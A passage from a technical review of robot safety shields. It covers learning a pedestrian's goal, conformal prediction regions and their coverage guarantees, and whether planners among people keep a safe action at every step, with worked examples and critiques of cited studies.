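Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time such a correction could take. They treat the robot's belief as part of the state and the person's actions as the input, then search for the actions that would change the belief fastest. In their example, the robot's model predicts that a pedestrian in a bookshop will walk to the door. The robot observes the pedestrian every 0.45 seconds and starts out unsure whether the model fits. To become 90% sure that it does not, the robot needs between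 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations. It learns faster in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from the door, than in a cramped corner, where every free path is consistent with heading for it.

These are the shortest possible times, and a real person's movements may be less informative. The times also increase if the initial confidence in the model is high, as it is in a relaxed shield. In the crossing example, a pedestrian who sets off at 2 m/s reaches the lane after one second, so even the shortest of these times would leave only a tenth of a second to react. More frequent observations might help, but the car would still need room to brake.

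One remedy is to stay cautious for as long as it could take to learn the other agent's goal. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a robot car turning left across the path of a driver who might go straight or also turn left. The car guards against both possibilities at first, then commits to guarding only against the one it considers more likely. When it started with no leaning either way and committed after a third of a second, the average closest gap between the cars was −0.76 m, meaning that they overlapped. When it waited for the longest time that learning could take, the average gap was 0.55 m, and it still got closer to its destination than a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout. That waiting time was calculated by assuming that the driver only took actions with a probability of at least 27% given their true goal, so the car could still commit too early if the driver were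 more erratic.

Confidence can also be slow to return. Bansal and colleagues calculated that a robot that initially assigns a 90% probability to a person moving at random needs 3.2 to 11.2 seconds to assign a 90% probability to the person walking straight ahead. This delay makes the robot less efficient but does not put the person at risk.

Another approach is to include learning in the safety game. In the belief-space shield that Hu studies, the state contains the robot's belief as well as everyone's position and speed. At each step, B contains the actions of every type of person whose probability under that belief is above a minimum. The solution to the game accounts for how B would change as new observations arrive, so the shield can rule out states in which the robot would learn too late. This again relies on the belief being accurate. If the probability of the person's true type falls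 below the minimum, B may leave out what they do next. An opponent may also try to mislead the robot.

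## Prediction regions and what coverage means

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, uses past forecast errors instead of a behaviour model's probabilities. It works with any forecast. It measures how far similar forecasts missed in recorded cases, then draws a prediction region around the new forecast that contains the true behaviour with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

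A coverage of 95% can refer to one moment or to a whole path. It can also be an average over hypothetical data sets, or over situations very different from the current one.

### The rank argument

Suppose a forecaster predicts where a pedestrian will be in 1.5 seconds, the time the car in the earlier example needs to clear the crossing. Its designers have recordings of 99 pedestrians that they did not use to train it. For each recording, they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This distance is the nonconformity score, and the recordings are the calibration data. The designers sort the scores, find that the 90th smallest is, say, 0.7 m, and draw a circle with that radius around the forecast for the next pedestrian. The circle will contain the pedestrian's true position with 90% probability.

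If the new pedestrian's score and the 99 calibration scores are exchangeable, reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list (ignoring ties). It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which happens with probability 90/100.

With N calibration scores and an allowed failure probability of α, the radius is the score with rank

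k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score stays within this radius with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise it. Without ties, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(N + 1), so rounding up costs little when N is large. Using N + 1 instead of N matters in small samples. With ten scores, the ninth smallest covers the next case with a probability of only 9/11, or 82%, so 90% coverage requires the tenth.

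*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes coverage as a pure rank event, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. With N recordings, a new score exceeds the largest recorded score with probability at most 1/(N + 1). For any coverage above N/(N + 1), the formula gives k = N + 1, and the only valid region is the whole space. A coverage of 95% therefore requires at least 19 recordings, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999.

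This argument does not require the forecaster to be accurate or the errors to follow a known distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly. A bad forecaster has large scores and therefore a large region, so 90% coverage does not show that a forecast is useful. The score can also measure more than a position on the ground. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) constructs regions for the joints of a person's body, for use in a shield.

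The argument requires exchangeability, which can fail when the world changes or when people react to the shielded agent. It also requires calibration data separate from the training data because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a model tends to overfit its training data and so makes smaller errors on it than on new cases. The lane-keeping bands of Driggs-Campbell and colleagues contained too few of the new paths for a similar reason. Widening the bands until they contained enough of a second set of recordings would have corrected this, at least for new paths exchangeable with that set.

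*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) objects that real data sets are often too small to split into training, calibration and test sets. It argues for training forecasters whose own Gaussian regions have the right coverage. This approach needs less data, but the coverage depends on the Gaussian model again.

### One moment or the whole path

The circle in the example covers a single moment, but a car has to avoid the pedestrian at every moment. Suppose a forecast contains 20 future positions, each with a 95% region. If the same 5% of paths fall outside the region at every step, 95% of paths stay inside all 20 regions. If falling outside at one step is independent of falling outside at the others, only 36% do (0.95²⁰). In the worst case, a different 5% of paths fall outside at each step, and no path stays inside all 20 regions.

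The 20 positions in one recording do not count as 20 calibration cases, because a person's successive positions depend on each other. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that calibration is still possible if each case is a complete, independently recorded path.

One way to cover the whole path is to divide α equally among the T steps, so that each region fails with probability at most α/T. The probability that at least one fails is then at most the sum, α, even if the errors are dependent. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023; preprint 2022) built a planner on this rule in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They describe their work as the first to give valid safety guarantees for planning among moving agents without assumptions about the forecaster or the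 form of the distribution of paths.

The planner calibrates its radii in advance, one for each combination of present time and future time. While the robot is moving, it repeats four steps:

1. It observes everyone's position.
2. It forecasts their positions over the planning horizon.
3. It finds the cheapest route that always stays farther from each forecast position than the safety distance plus the radius.
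4. It carries out only the first action of that route.

Because the robot replans after every action, each action depends only on the region one step ahead. The guarantee therefore requires all T one-step regions to contain the pedestrians' actual positions, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. It also requires the planner to find an acceptable route every time, and the pedestrians to behave the same whatever the robot does.

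Lindemann and colleagues first tested the planner among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They trained a neural network on 2,000 recordings and calibrated it on another 2,000, with α = 5%. Dividing this 5% among the 20 steps allowed each step a failure probability of 0.25%, so each radius was the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 scores. Each score was the largest error among the three pedestrians, so one radius covered them all. Separate 95% regions for three people might all hold at once only 85% of the time. In 498 of 500 test recordings, the pedestrians stayed inside every region forecast at the start. This rate of 99.6% is well above the required 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary. Replanning reduced the average penalty for the robot's route, which penalised speed, from 414 to 367.

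In the second test, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. At 95% confidence, this excludes failure rates above about 4.7%, just below the 5% that the theorem allows. But the test did not quite follow the theorem. Each 30-second run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided α by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration recordings. Over 60 steps, this guarantees safety with a probability of only 90%. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each look-ahead distance, and let the planner relax the safety constraint so that it always had a solution. The test therefore shows that a modified planner worked well in this scene, but does not confirm the theorem.

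### Scoring the largest error

The alternative is to score each recorded path by its largest error at any step, then apply the rank argument once with all of α. If the new path's largest error is within the radius, so are all its other errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a tube around the forecast path.

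A tube of constant radius is too wide near the start, because errors usually grow with time and the last steps determine the maximum. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore multiply the error eₜ at each step by a weight wₜ:

R = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T)

If C is the calibrated bound on R, the radius at step t is C/wₜ. A step with one-fifth the weight of another gets a radius five times as large, so the tube can widen with time. An optimiser chooses weights that add up to one and make C as small as possible. It has to use different recordings from those that later set C, because otherwise the calibration scores would not be exchangeable with a new score.

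Cleaveland and colleagues compared both methods on the same type of pedestrian simulator, again with 20 steps and α = 5%. They used 50 paths to choose the weights and 596 to set C. On average over 100 random splits of the data, 95.6% of new paths stayed inside the weighted regions and 99.5% stayed inside the regions with divided α, which were much larger. For forecasts of a simulated fighter jet's altitude, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Weighting reduced the size of the regions less for the jet, which they attribute to a shorter tail of large errors.

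The space saved also depends on how errors at different steps of a path are related. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the forecast error is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in both horizontal directions. We can then calculate the radius each method needs for 95% coverage of the whole path.

| | α divided among 20 steps | Largest error on each path |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest recordings for a finite region | 399 | 19 |
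| Rank used with 2,000 recordings | 1,996th | 1,901st |
| Radius if a path has the same error at every step | 3.46σ | 2.45σ |
| Radius if errors are independent | 3.46σ | 3.45σ |

Dividing α across the time steps makes the prediction regions barely larger than necessary if the errors at different steps are independent. But if a path that is badly forecast at one step is badly forecast at all of them, dividing α makes the radius 41% larger than necessary, which doubles the area. Pedestrian errors are probably closer to the second case, since someone who turns left unexpectedly stays to the left of the forecast.

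Dividing α also needs more data. When Cleaveland and colleagues divided α with at most 646 calibration paths, they had to use the largest recorded error at every step, so one unusual path could set the radius. The weighted method used the 568th of 596 scores, which is less sensitive to outliers, but it needed extra recordings to fit the weights.

Researchers still use both methods, and mixtures of them. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) divides the failure probability among the steps and gives each of several forecasters its own radius. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) take the largest error over a whole run for each look-ahead time. The region for each look-ahead time then holds throughout the run with the stated probability, but the probability that all the regions hold together can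 be lower.

### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 90% in the rank argument is an average over two random draws, the 99 calibration pedestrians and the new one. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. But a manufacturer calibrates once and then uses the same radius for every pedestrian the car meets. If the 99 were unusually predictable, the radius will be too small to cover 90% of those pedestrians.

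For independent recordings, the coverage that a particular calibration set provides follows a known distribution. Replace each score with the fraction of the population that has a smaller score. If there are no ties, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of N uniform numbers has the distribution

coverage ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k)

The coverage distribution has mean k/(N + 1), which is the marginal coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the distribution's lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that yields low coverage.

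For 99 recordings and the 90th smallest score, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. Using the 95th smallest score instead cuts the chance of falling below 90% to 2.5% but makes the region larger. The designers can also collect more data; with 999 recordings, the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases are needed for a given level of confidence.

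Binny and Dixit choose this calibration-conditional guarantee because the marginal one strictly needs a fresh calibration set for every new prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula that needs more data. It reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where N is the number of recordings and δ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, this formula needs at least 150 recordings to give a usable region, whereas the Beta distribution needs 29. Both calculations assume that the recordings are independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that exchangeability alone is enough for marginal coverage but not for the calibration-conditional guarantee.

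The same variation affects tests of coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that a finite test set adds random error, so measured coverage varies more than true coverage. If the designers calibrate on 99 pedestrians and test on another 100, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points. A result of 86% would therefore be unsurprising for a valid method with 90% marginal coverage.

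Using more recordings to improve the weights has a similar drawback. When Cleaveland and colleagues used 400 of 1,000 fighter-jet paths for the weights instead of 100, the regions became slightly smaller. But this left fewer paths for calibration, and the standard deviation of the measured coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### Coverage for this pedestrian at night

Even a perfectly calibrated radius can fail far more often in some situations than in others. Suppose that 90% of recorded pedestrians cross by day and 10% at night, when the camera's view is poorer and the forecasts are worse. A region that covers 93% of pedestrians by day and 63% at night has an overall (marginal) coverage of 90%, but someone crossing at night has a 37% chance of being outside it. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that users of a method with marginal coverage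 need to measure how close it comes to the stated coverage in each situation.

If the situations fall into a few groups, designers can calibrate each group separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives at least 1 − α coverage within every group if the designers define the groups without looking at the calibration data. But each group then has fewer recordings. If ten of the 99 pedestrians crossed at night, the night radius has to be the largest of the ten scores, and there is still an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it covers fewer than 80% of pedestrians at night. Coverage at night is also an average over lit and unlit streets and over people in light and dark clothing.

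No method can usefully continue this refinement down to every exact situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if situations vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% coverage in each of them, for every possible distribution, must return useless regions. To see why, suppose another world is identical to ours except that, very rarely, a person is in one exact situation, with a particular position, speed and light level, and always sprints across the road. If that situation is rare enough, calibration data from the two worlds will almost certainly look the same, so the method must give nearly the same regions in both. In the other world, its region for that situation must include the sprint at least 90% of the time, so the same must be true in ours. This argument applies to every other conceivable response. When the response is a number on an unbounded scale, the region must therefore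 be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

Researchers can still adapt regions to the situation without guaranteeing exact coverage in each situation. One approach is to use the error divided by the forecaster's uncertainty estimate as the score. The region then expands when the estimated uncertainty is high, and calibration corrects the overall scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also starts from a neural network's uncertainty estimates, in this case for a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. It converts these into uncertainty about position and calibrates the regions separately for each time step, but its target is still marginal coverage at each step. If the network's uncertainty estimate is the same for a driver who is about to swerve as for one who is not, the region will be too small for the swerve.

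Another approach divides the joint state of all the agents into cells and calibrates each cell separately. Wang, Gao and Yin proposed such a method in 2025, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Four variables with ten intervals each give 10,000 cells. If each cell needs at least nine recordings for 90% coverage, the method needs at least 90,000 recordings, even if they are spread evenly across the cells.

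### Regions in several pieces

A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross. A single circle that covers both possibilities also covers the space between them, where the pedestrian is unlikely to be, and so can block a route that is free. A region in two pieces avoids this problem, and the rank argument also applies to it because the score can have any form.

One method draws many sample forecasts and uses the distance from the true position to the nearest sample as the score. The region is then a set of balls, one around each sample. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, reviews this method among others. Many overlapping balls are awkward for a planner, so *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) aims for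 a few simple shapes. It sorts past forecast errors into clusters, fits a convex shape such as an ellipsoid or a box around each cluster, and combines the shapes into one score. It then uses separate recordings to set the final size.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a single box, a union of regions from a standard mixture model, and its own union of regions, one for each type of movement. On recorded pedestrian and traffic data, all three reached about 90% coverage. In one open pedestrian area, the new regions had a volume 9.5 orders of magnitude smaller than the single box. Because the volume is measured in 24 dimensions, this corresponds to edges only about 2.5 times shorter in each dimension, which is still a large gain for a robot looking for a gap. The new method had the smallest regions in four of the five pedestrian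 scenes. In the fifth, the mixture model's regions were smaller by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 1.4 times shorter in each dimension.

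## When coverage makes a shield safe

Coverage concerns what people do, but a shield controls only what the robot does. An argument from coverage to safety needs three premises:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, the other agents stay inside their prediction regions for the whole run, for every forecast the shield relies on.
2. At every step, the shield has an action that keeps the robot clear of those regions.
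3. While the shield is running, the others behave as they did in the calibration data.

If all three hold, the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian, and the prediction region has a radius of 0.7 m. The shield keeps the car at least 1.2 m from the forecast position, so the car is at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian if the pedestrian is within 0.7 m of that position. Lindemann and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any safety margin that changes by at most L for each metre a person moves. Their planner requires the margin at the forecast position to be at least L times the radius.

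Every run in which the other agents stay inside their predicted regions is safe, so the probability of a safe run is at least the probability that they stay inside. That probability comes from the calibration data, so it holds only if the other agents behave as they did when the data were recorded. It also applies to each run separately. With α = 5%, a car that makes 20 runs a day could expect up to one run a day in which an agent leaves its region.

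A low collision rate is weak evidence that the premises hold, because collisions can be much rarer than misses. When a pedestrian leaves the predicted region by turning away from the road, for example, the prediction has missed but the pedestrian is in no danger.

### Coverage for every forecast

Over a run of 20 steps, a robot that plans once relies on 20 prediction regions, all forecast at the start. A robot that replans at every step receives 20 regions at the start, 19 one step later, and so on, for a total of 210. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues needs only the 20 one-step regions to hold because its theorem assumes that an acceptable action will exist at every later step. Proving that such an action exists requires the longer-range regions too.

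Many planners have weaker coverage guarantees than this. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans routes for a robot that balances on a ball, notes that the guarantee for its prediction regions applies only to each step of a forecast separately. Dividing α among the steps would extend the guarantee to one whole forecast, but not to all the forecasts made during a run.

Dividing an α of 10% among 210 regions would leave less than 0.05% for each, and the rank rule would then need at least 2,099 calibration paths. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, avoid this by extending the largest-error score to every forecast made during the run:

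R = max over all t < τ of ‖Y(τ) − Ŷ(τ|t)‖ / σ(τ|t)

Here Y(τ) is the true position at time τ, and Ŷ(τ|t) is the position forecast for time τ at the earlier time t. The divisor σ(τ|t) is the largest error for that pair of times in the training data, and it serves the same purpose as the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues. With one calibrated bound on R, the probability that all 210 regions contain their true positions is at least 1 − α.

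Stamouli and colleagues calibrated this score on 610 simulated paths with α = 10%, so about 90% of new paths should have stayed inside all their regions. In the test, 973 of 1,000 paths stayed inside, which is more than four standard deviations above 90%. Perhaps fewer forecasts were counted in the test than the guarantee covers, or the new paths were easier to predict than the calibration paths. The earlier planner by Lindemann and colleagues divides α among the steps, and its regions contained 984 of the 1,000 paths.

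### Running out of acceptable actions

Even when every prediction region contains the agent's actual position, a forecast can change enough from one step to the next to leave the shield with no safe action. Suppose the car in the running example is 10 m from the crossing and moving at 10 m/s. The forecast puts the pedestrian 2 m from the lane when the car passes, and the region around that point has a radius of 1.2 m. The region's nearest point is 0.8 m from the lane, so the shield lets the car continue.

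A tenth of a second later, the pedestrian has leaned forward. The new forecast puts them 1 m from the lane with a radius of 1.15 m, so the region now reaches 0.15 m into the lane. The car is 9 m from the crossing. If it continues, it occupies the crossing from 0.9 to 1.4 seconds later. If it brakes, it reaches the crossing at about 3.2 m/s and stops 1 m past the edge. Neither action keeps the car out of the new region, although the old and new regions may well both contain the pedestrian.

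A shield that widens an action bound has the same problem. Restoring the 2 m/s limit changes which states count as safe, but the car is still 9 m from the crossing and needs 10 m to stop.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026), which deals with obstacles hidden from the robot's view, explicitly requires that whenever a new prediction arrives, the robot's current state lie in the new set of states from which it can recover. This set may change abruptly with each prediction, and it need not contain all of the old set. If it contains the current state, the proof covers the time until the next update.

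But a designer can rarely be sure in advance that this condition will hold. If any update might restore the worst-case bound, only states in the worst-case safe set are certain to meet it. A shield that kept the robot in that set at every update would be as restrictive as the worst-case shield. To make the shield less restrictive, the designer must either model which observations could trigger the wider bound, as in the belief-space game that Hu studies, or accept that an update will sometimes come too late to guarantee safety.

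The missing property is called recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Lindemann and colleagues assume it, arguing that people's positions change little from step to step and that regions usually shrink as the forecast time approaches. In the example above, the region's radius shrank from 1.2 m to 1.15 m, but its centre moved by a metre.

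Later planners often make the same assumption. *When Environments Shift* (2026) and *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* both make it a condition of their safety theorems. *HumanHalo* (2025), which presents a planner for three-dimensional movement among people, explains why it cannot derive the property. Its constraint keeps the robot out of the reachable region at the next step, but does not require the plan to end somewhere the robot can stay safe. The planner found a solution throughout every nominal test run, but this does not rule out failures in other scenes.

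### Keeping the old regions

Stamouli and colleagues prove recursive feasibility by continuing to use regions from earlier forecasts. Their guarantee covers all the regions together, so when it holds, the pedestrian is inside both the old region and the new one. In the example, the old region extends from 0.8 to 3.2 m from the lane, and the new one from 0.15 m inside the lane to 2.15 m outside it. The pedestrian must therefore be between 0.8 and 2.15 m from the lane, and the car can safely continue.

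With a single pedestrian, their planner accepts a position if it lies outside at least one of the regions forecast for that time, whether the forecast is old or new. A new forecast can add acceptable positions but never remove any, so the rest of the previous plan always remains available. The proof requires that a plan exists at the start and that every plan extends to the end of the run, since a shorter plan could lead into a dead end.

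They demonstrated the difference on one test path, where a robot had to reach a target in 20 steps among three simulated pedestrians. Under the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, the target was acceptable at the start but fell inside an unsafe area two steps later, which left the planner without a solution. The new planner always had a solution. This one path shows that the problem can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

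The method works poorly when the regions do not overlap. Suppose the pedestrian strides forward, and the second forecast puts them 0.5 m inside the lane, again with a radius of 1.15 m. This region ends 0.65 m outside the lane, and the old one begins at 0.8 m, so the pedestrian cannot be in both. At least one region does not contain the pedestrian, so the guarantee does not cover this run. The planner would still let the car continue because the old region is clear of the lane, even though the newer forecast is probably better.

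The probability 1 − α is an average over all runs, and the robot's observations during a run can reveal that this run is an exception. A shield could check for contradictory regions and brake when they appear. The theorem would not cover what happened next, but braking would usually be better than relying on a forecast that the pedestrian's movement has already made doubtful.

Another way to ensure recursive feasibility is to keep the regions fixed. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) does this for systems with linear motion and random disturbances, calculating the regions before the run and tightening the planner's constraints to match. At each step, the robot can follow the rest of its previous plan and add one action from a fixed controller, so a feasible plan at the start guarantees one at every later step. This suits disturbances whose statistics the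 designer can measure beforehand, but a robot among pedestrians would lose the benefit of updating the regions as it observes how people move.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks for when a robot has no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that the designers have verified in advance for every state in which it may operate. If that fails, it reverses to the last state that offered an acceptable action, then searches more candidate actions over a shorter horizon, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. For the car 9 m from the crossing, no braking manoeuvre would pass verification against a pedestrian who can move at 2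 m/s. The designers would have to keep the car out of such states, which again means making it slow down for people who are standing still.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that safety at every step is often unattainable when the environment is unknown and changing. They instead limit how often the system may break a constraint in the long run and the average severity of violations. The control problem then still has a solution after a violation, and the controller can try to limit the damage. In the example, braking would reduce the car's speed at the crossing from 10 m/s to 3.2 m/s. This is a sensible aim once a collision has become possible, but it guarantees less than safety at every step.

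### A filter trained with penalties

In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) trained a neural network to act as a shield. At each step, their system forecasts the other agents' positions for the next seven steps (0.7 seconds) and simulates what a reinforcement-learning policy would do in that time. The network takes the forecasts, the simulated path and the radii of the prediction regions as input. It outputs seven actions, and the robot carries out the first. During training, the network learns to stay close to the policy's path and is penalized for coming closer to a forecast position than the region's radius plus 0.5 m.

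A penalty discourages the robot from entering a region but does not prevent it. The network's output goes to the robot unchecked, so a safe action must exist and the network must output it. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the network achieving its training objective, which it does only approximately.

They tested the filter in simulation with two, four and six other agents. The controller was either the learned policy or ORCA, a collision-avoidance method based on fixed geometric rules. The table shows the results with four other agents, with 1,000 runs per row.

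| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned policy with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter prevented about four-fifths of the learned policy's collisions and made its journeys 10% longer. It also reduced timeouts for both controllers. Unfiltered ORCA still collided less often than the filtered policy, but it timed out more than three times as often.

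Strawn and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 1% and note that the collision rate was consistent with it. There were ten collisions in 1,000 runs, which is exactly 1%, but at 95% confidence this result rules out only true rates above about 1.7%. An agent can also leave its predicted region without causing a collision, so even a much lower collision rate would not confirm that the regions had the stated coverage.

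The radii used for these results cannot have come from the published calculation. That rule divides the 1% by the length of a run, given as T = 80 steps, which leaves 0.0125% for each step. With 1,000 calibration paths, the required rank is ⌈1,001 × 0.999875⌉ = 1,001. There are only 1,000 scores, so the rule returns an infinite radius, but Strawn and colleagues plot finite ones. A finite radius would require at least 7,999 paths.

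Dividing the failure probability by the forecast length, H = 7, gives a rank of 1,000, so each radius would be the largest error in the calibration data. This may be what they did, but the 99% probability then applies to one seven-step forecast, not a run of 80 steps. Even if we count only the one-step regions and assume the radii are valid throughout the run, the chance of a miss is up to 1 in 1,001 at each step. Over 80 steps, the upper bound is about 8%, eight times the stated failure probability.

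Strawn and colleagues also tested whether interacting changed the agents' behaviour. They sorted test paths into four groups by the smallest distance between any two agents and compared the forecast errors. The errors looked nearly identical in the three groups with distances below 3.5 m but differed in the fourth, which contained fewer paths. They conclude that the agents' behaviour did not change significantly.

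This comparison shows that the forecasts were about equally accurate in close and moderately close encounters. It does not compare the other agents' behaviour with and without the filter, so it cannot show whether they act differently when the filter is on. Some indirect evidence comes from 1,000 further runs with the filter on, in which the regions contained the true positions 99% of the time. But if this figure counts individual forecasts, and misses are independent, 55% of 80-step runs would contain at least one miss.

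### Winning regions around forecasts

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, compute a safe set at every step from the latest forecasts, whereas the network of Strawn and colleagues never computes one. Their robot moves on a grid among pedestrians. When it chooses a direction, it moves two cells with 90% probability and one cell with 10%, and it can sense only which 2 × 2 block it is in. The algorithm therefore works with belief supports, which are sets of cells the robot might be in.

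At each step, the shield forecasts the pedestrians' positions for the next three steps, with a prediction region for each. It then works backwards:

1. List every belief support that the robot could reach within three steps.
2. For each future step, mark a belief support as unsafe if any of its cells is too close to a prediction region for that step.
3. Put every belief support that is not unsafe at step three into the winning region for step three.
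4. Put a belief support into the winning region for step two if it is not unsafe at step two and the robot has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region for step three.
5. Do the same for step one, using the winning region for step two.

The robot's planner simulates many possible futures and discards any action that could take the robot out of these winning regions.

This is the backward calculation of the safety game with two changes. Fixed regions replace the other agents' moves, so the shield can use data on how people really walk. The calculation also stops after three steps instead of continuing until the safe set no longer changes. A state in the last winning region is clear of pedestrians at step three, but the robot may have no safe action after that. If the simulated future extends beyond three steps, the shield does not check the later actions.

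The short horizon matters less for a robot that can change direction at every step than for a vehicle. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. A shield with a 1.5-second horizon would cover only the next 30 m, so by the time a crossing came within that range, the car could no longer stop before it.

Sheng and colleagues tested the shield with recorded pedestrians from three public data sets, running each method 100 times for each crowd size. The failure probability was 5%, and the robot had to stay at least half a cell from everyone. The table shows the average share of time it kept that distance, and each range covers three crowd sizes.

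| Data set | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield that treats forecasts as exact | Shield with prediction regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 45–65 | 87.2–89.3% | 94.3–95.1% | 96.7–97.5% |
| Hotel | 35–55 | 92.1–94.4% | 95.7–96.9% | 98.2–98.8% |
| GC | 160–200 | 89.5–91.0% | 93.1–94.3% | 95.1–96.3% |

The shield with prediction regions exceeded 95% in all nine cases. A shield that treated forecasts as exact produced more than half of the improvement, and the regions added one to three percentage points. In the densest data set, GC, the shielded robot took 71 to 74 seconds to reach its goal, compared with about 40 seconds without a shield. Most of this delay also appeared with the shield without regions. Computing the winning regions and checking actions added only 0.07 seconds to each planning step.

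Being safe 95% of the time is a much weaker guarantee than being safe in 95% of runs. If every run has 100 steps, including five unsafe steps, the robot is safe 95% of the time but never completes a safe run. Conversely, if 95% of equally long runs are safe throughout, at least 95% of all steps are safe.

The results show signs of this. For GC, the closest distance in each run averaged between 0.24 and 0.28, about half the required distance if both are in grid cells. Given these averages and their standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality (a limit on how often a quantity can lie far above its mean) implies that the robot came too close to someone in at least 60% of the runs. The share of time also counts a near miss the same as a catastrophic failure, which is why Wu and colleagues object to such measures.

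Sheng and colleagues prove a theorem about an average over unlimited time. Their shield adjusts the size of its regions as it runs, and the errors need time to average out. With their settings and a starting failure level of 5%, the guaranteed share of safe steps after T steps is about 0.95 − 64/T. The guarantee is only about 31% for the first 100 steps and comes within one percentage point of 95% after about 6,400 steps. The measured results were far better than the guarantee, so the theorem explains little of the shield's performance in runs of ordinary length.

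The proof also assumes that the robot can always choose an action that leads into the winning region. The pedestrians followed recorded paths and could not react to the robot, so the test could not show whether the shield might change their behaviour.

### Calibrating the safety value

The methods above calibrate errors in position, but not every such error matters for safety. Suppose a robot forecasts that a pedestrian will be 3 m straight ahead. The actual distance is 3.04 m if the pedestrian is half a metre to the side of that point, but 2.5 m if they are half a metre closer to the robot. Both errors are the same size under a circular prediction region.

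Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, calibrate the error in a safety value instead. They start with a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here it is the squared distance between robot and pedestrian minus 1 m², so the two have to stay at least 1 m apart. The robot may choose an action only if

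B = (rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0

The distance may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches 1 m. (Their formula also subtracts a small allowance for the time between control steps.)

B depends on what the pedestrian does next, so the robot can only predict it, as B̂. Gonzales and colleagues use recorded interactions from a simulator to find a margin λ for the difference between B and B̂. Their method, conformal risk control, limits the average amount by which the error exceeds λ, rather than how often it does. Errors within λ count as zero, and the average must be at most α. The limit also includes a term for departures from exchangeability, which they describe as hard to compute but probably small.

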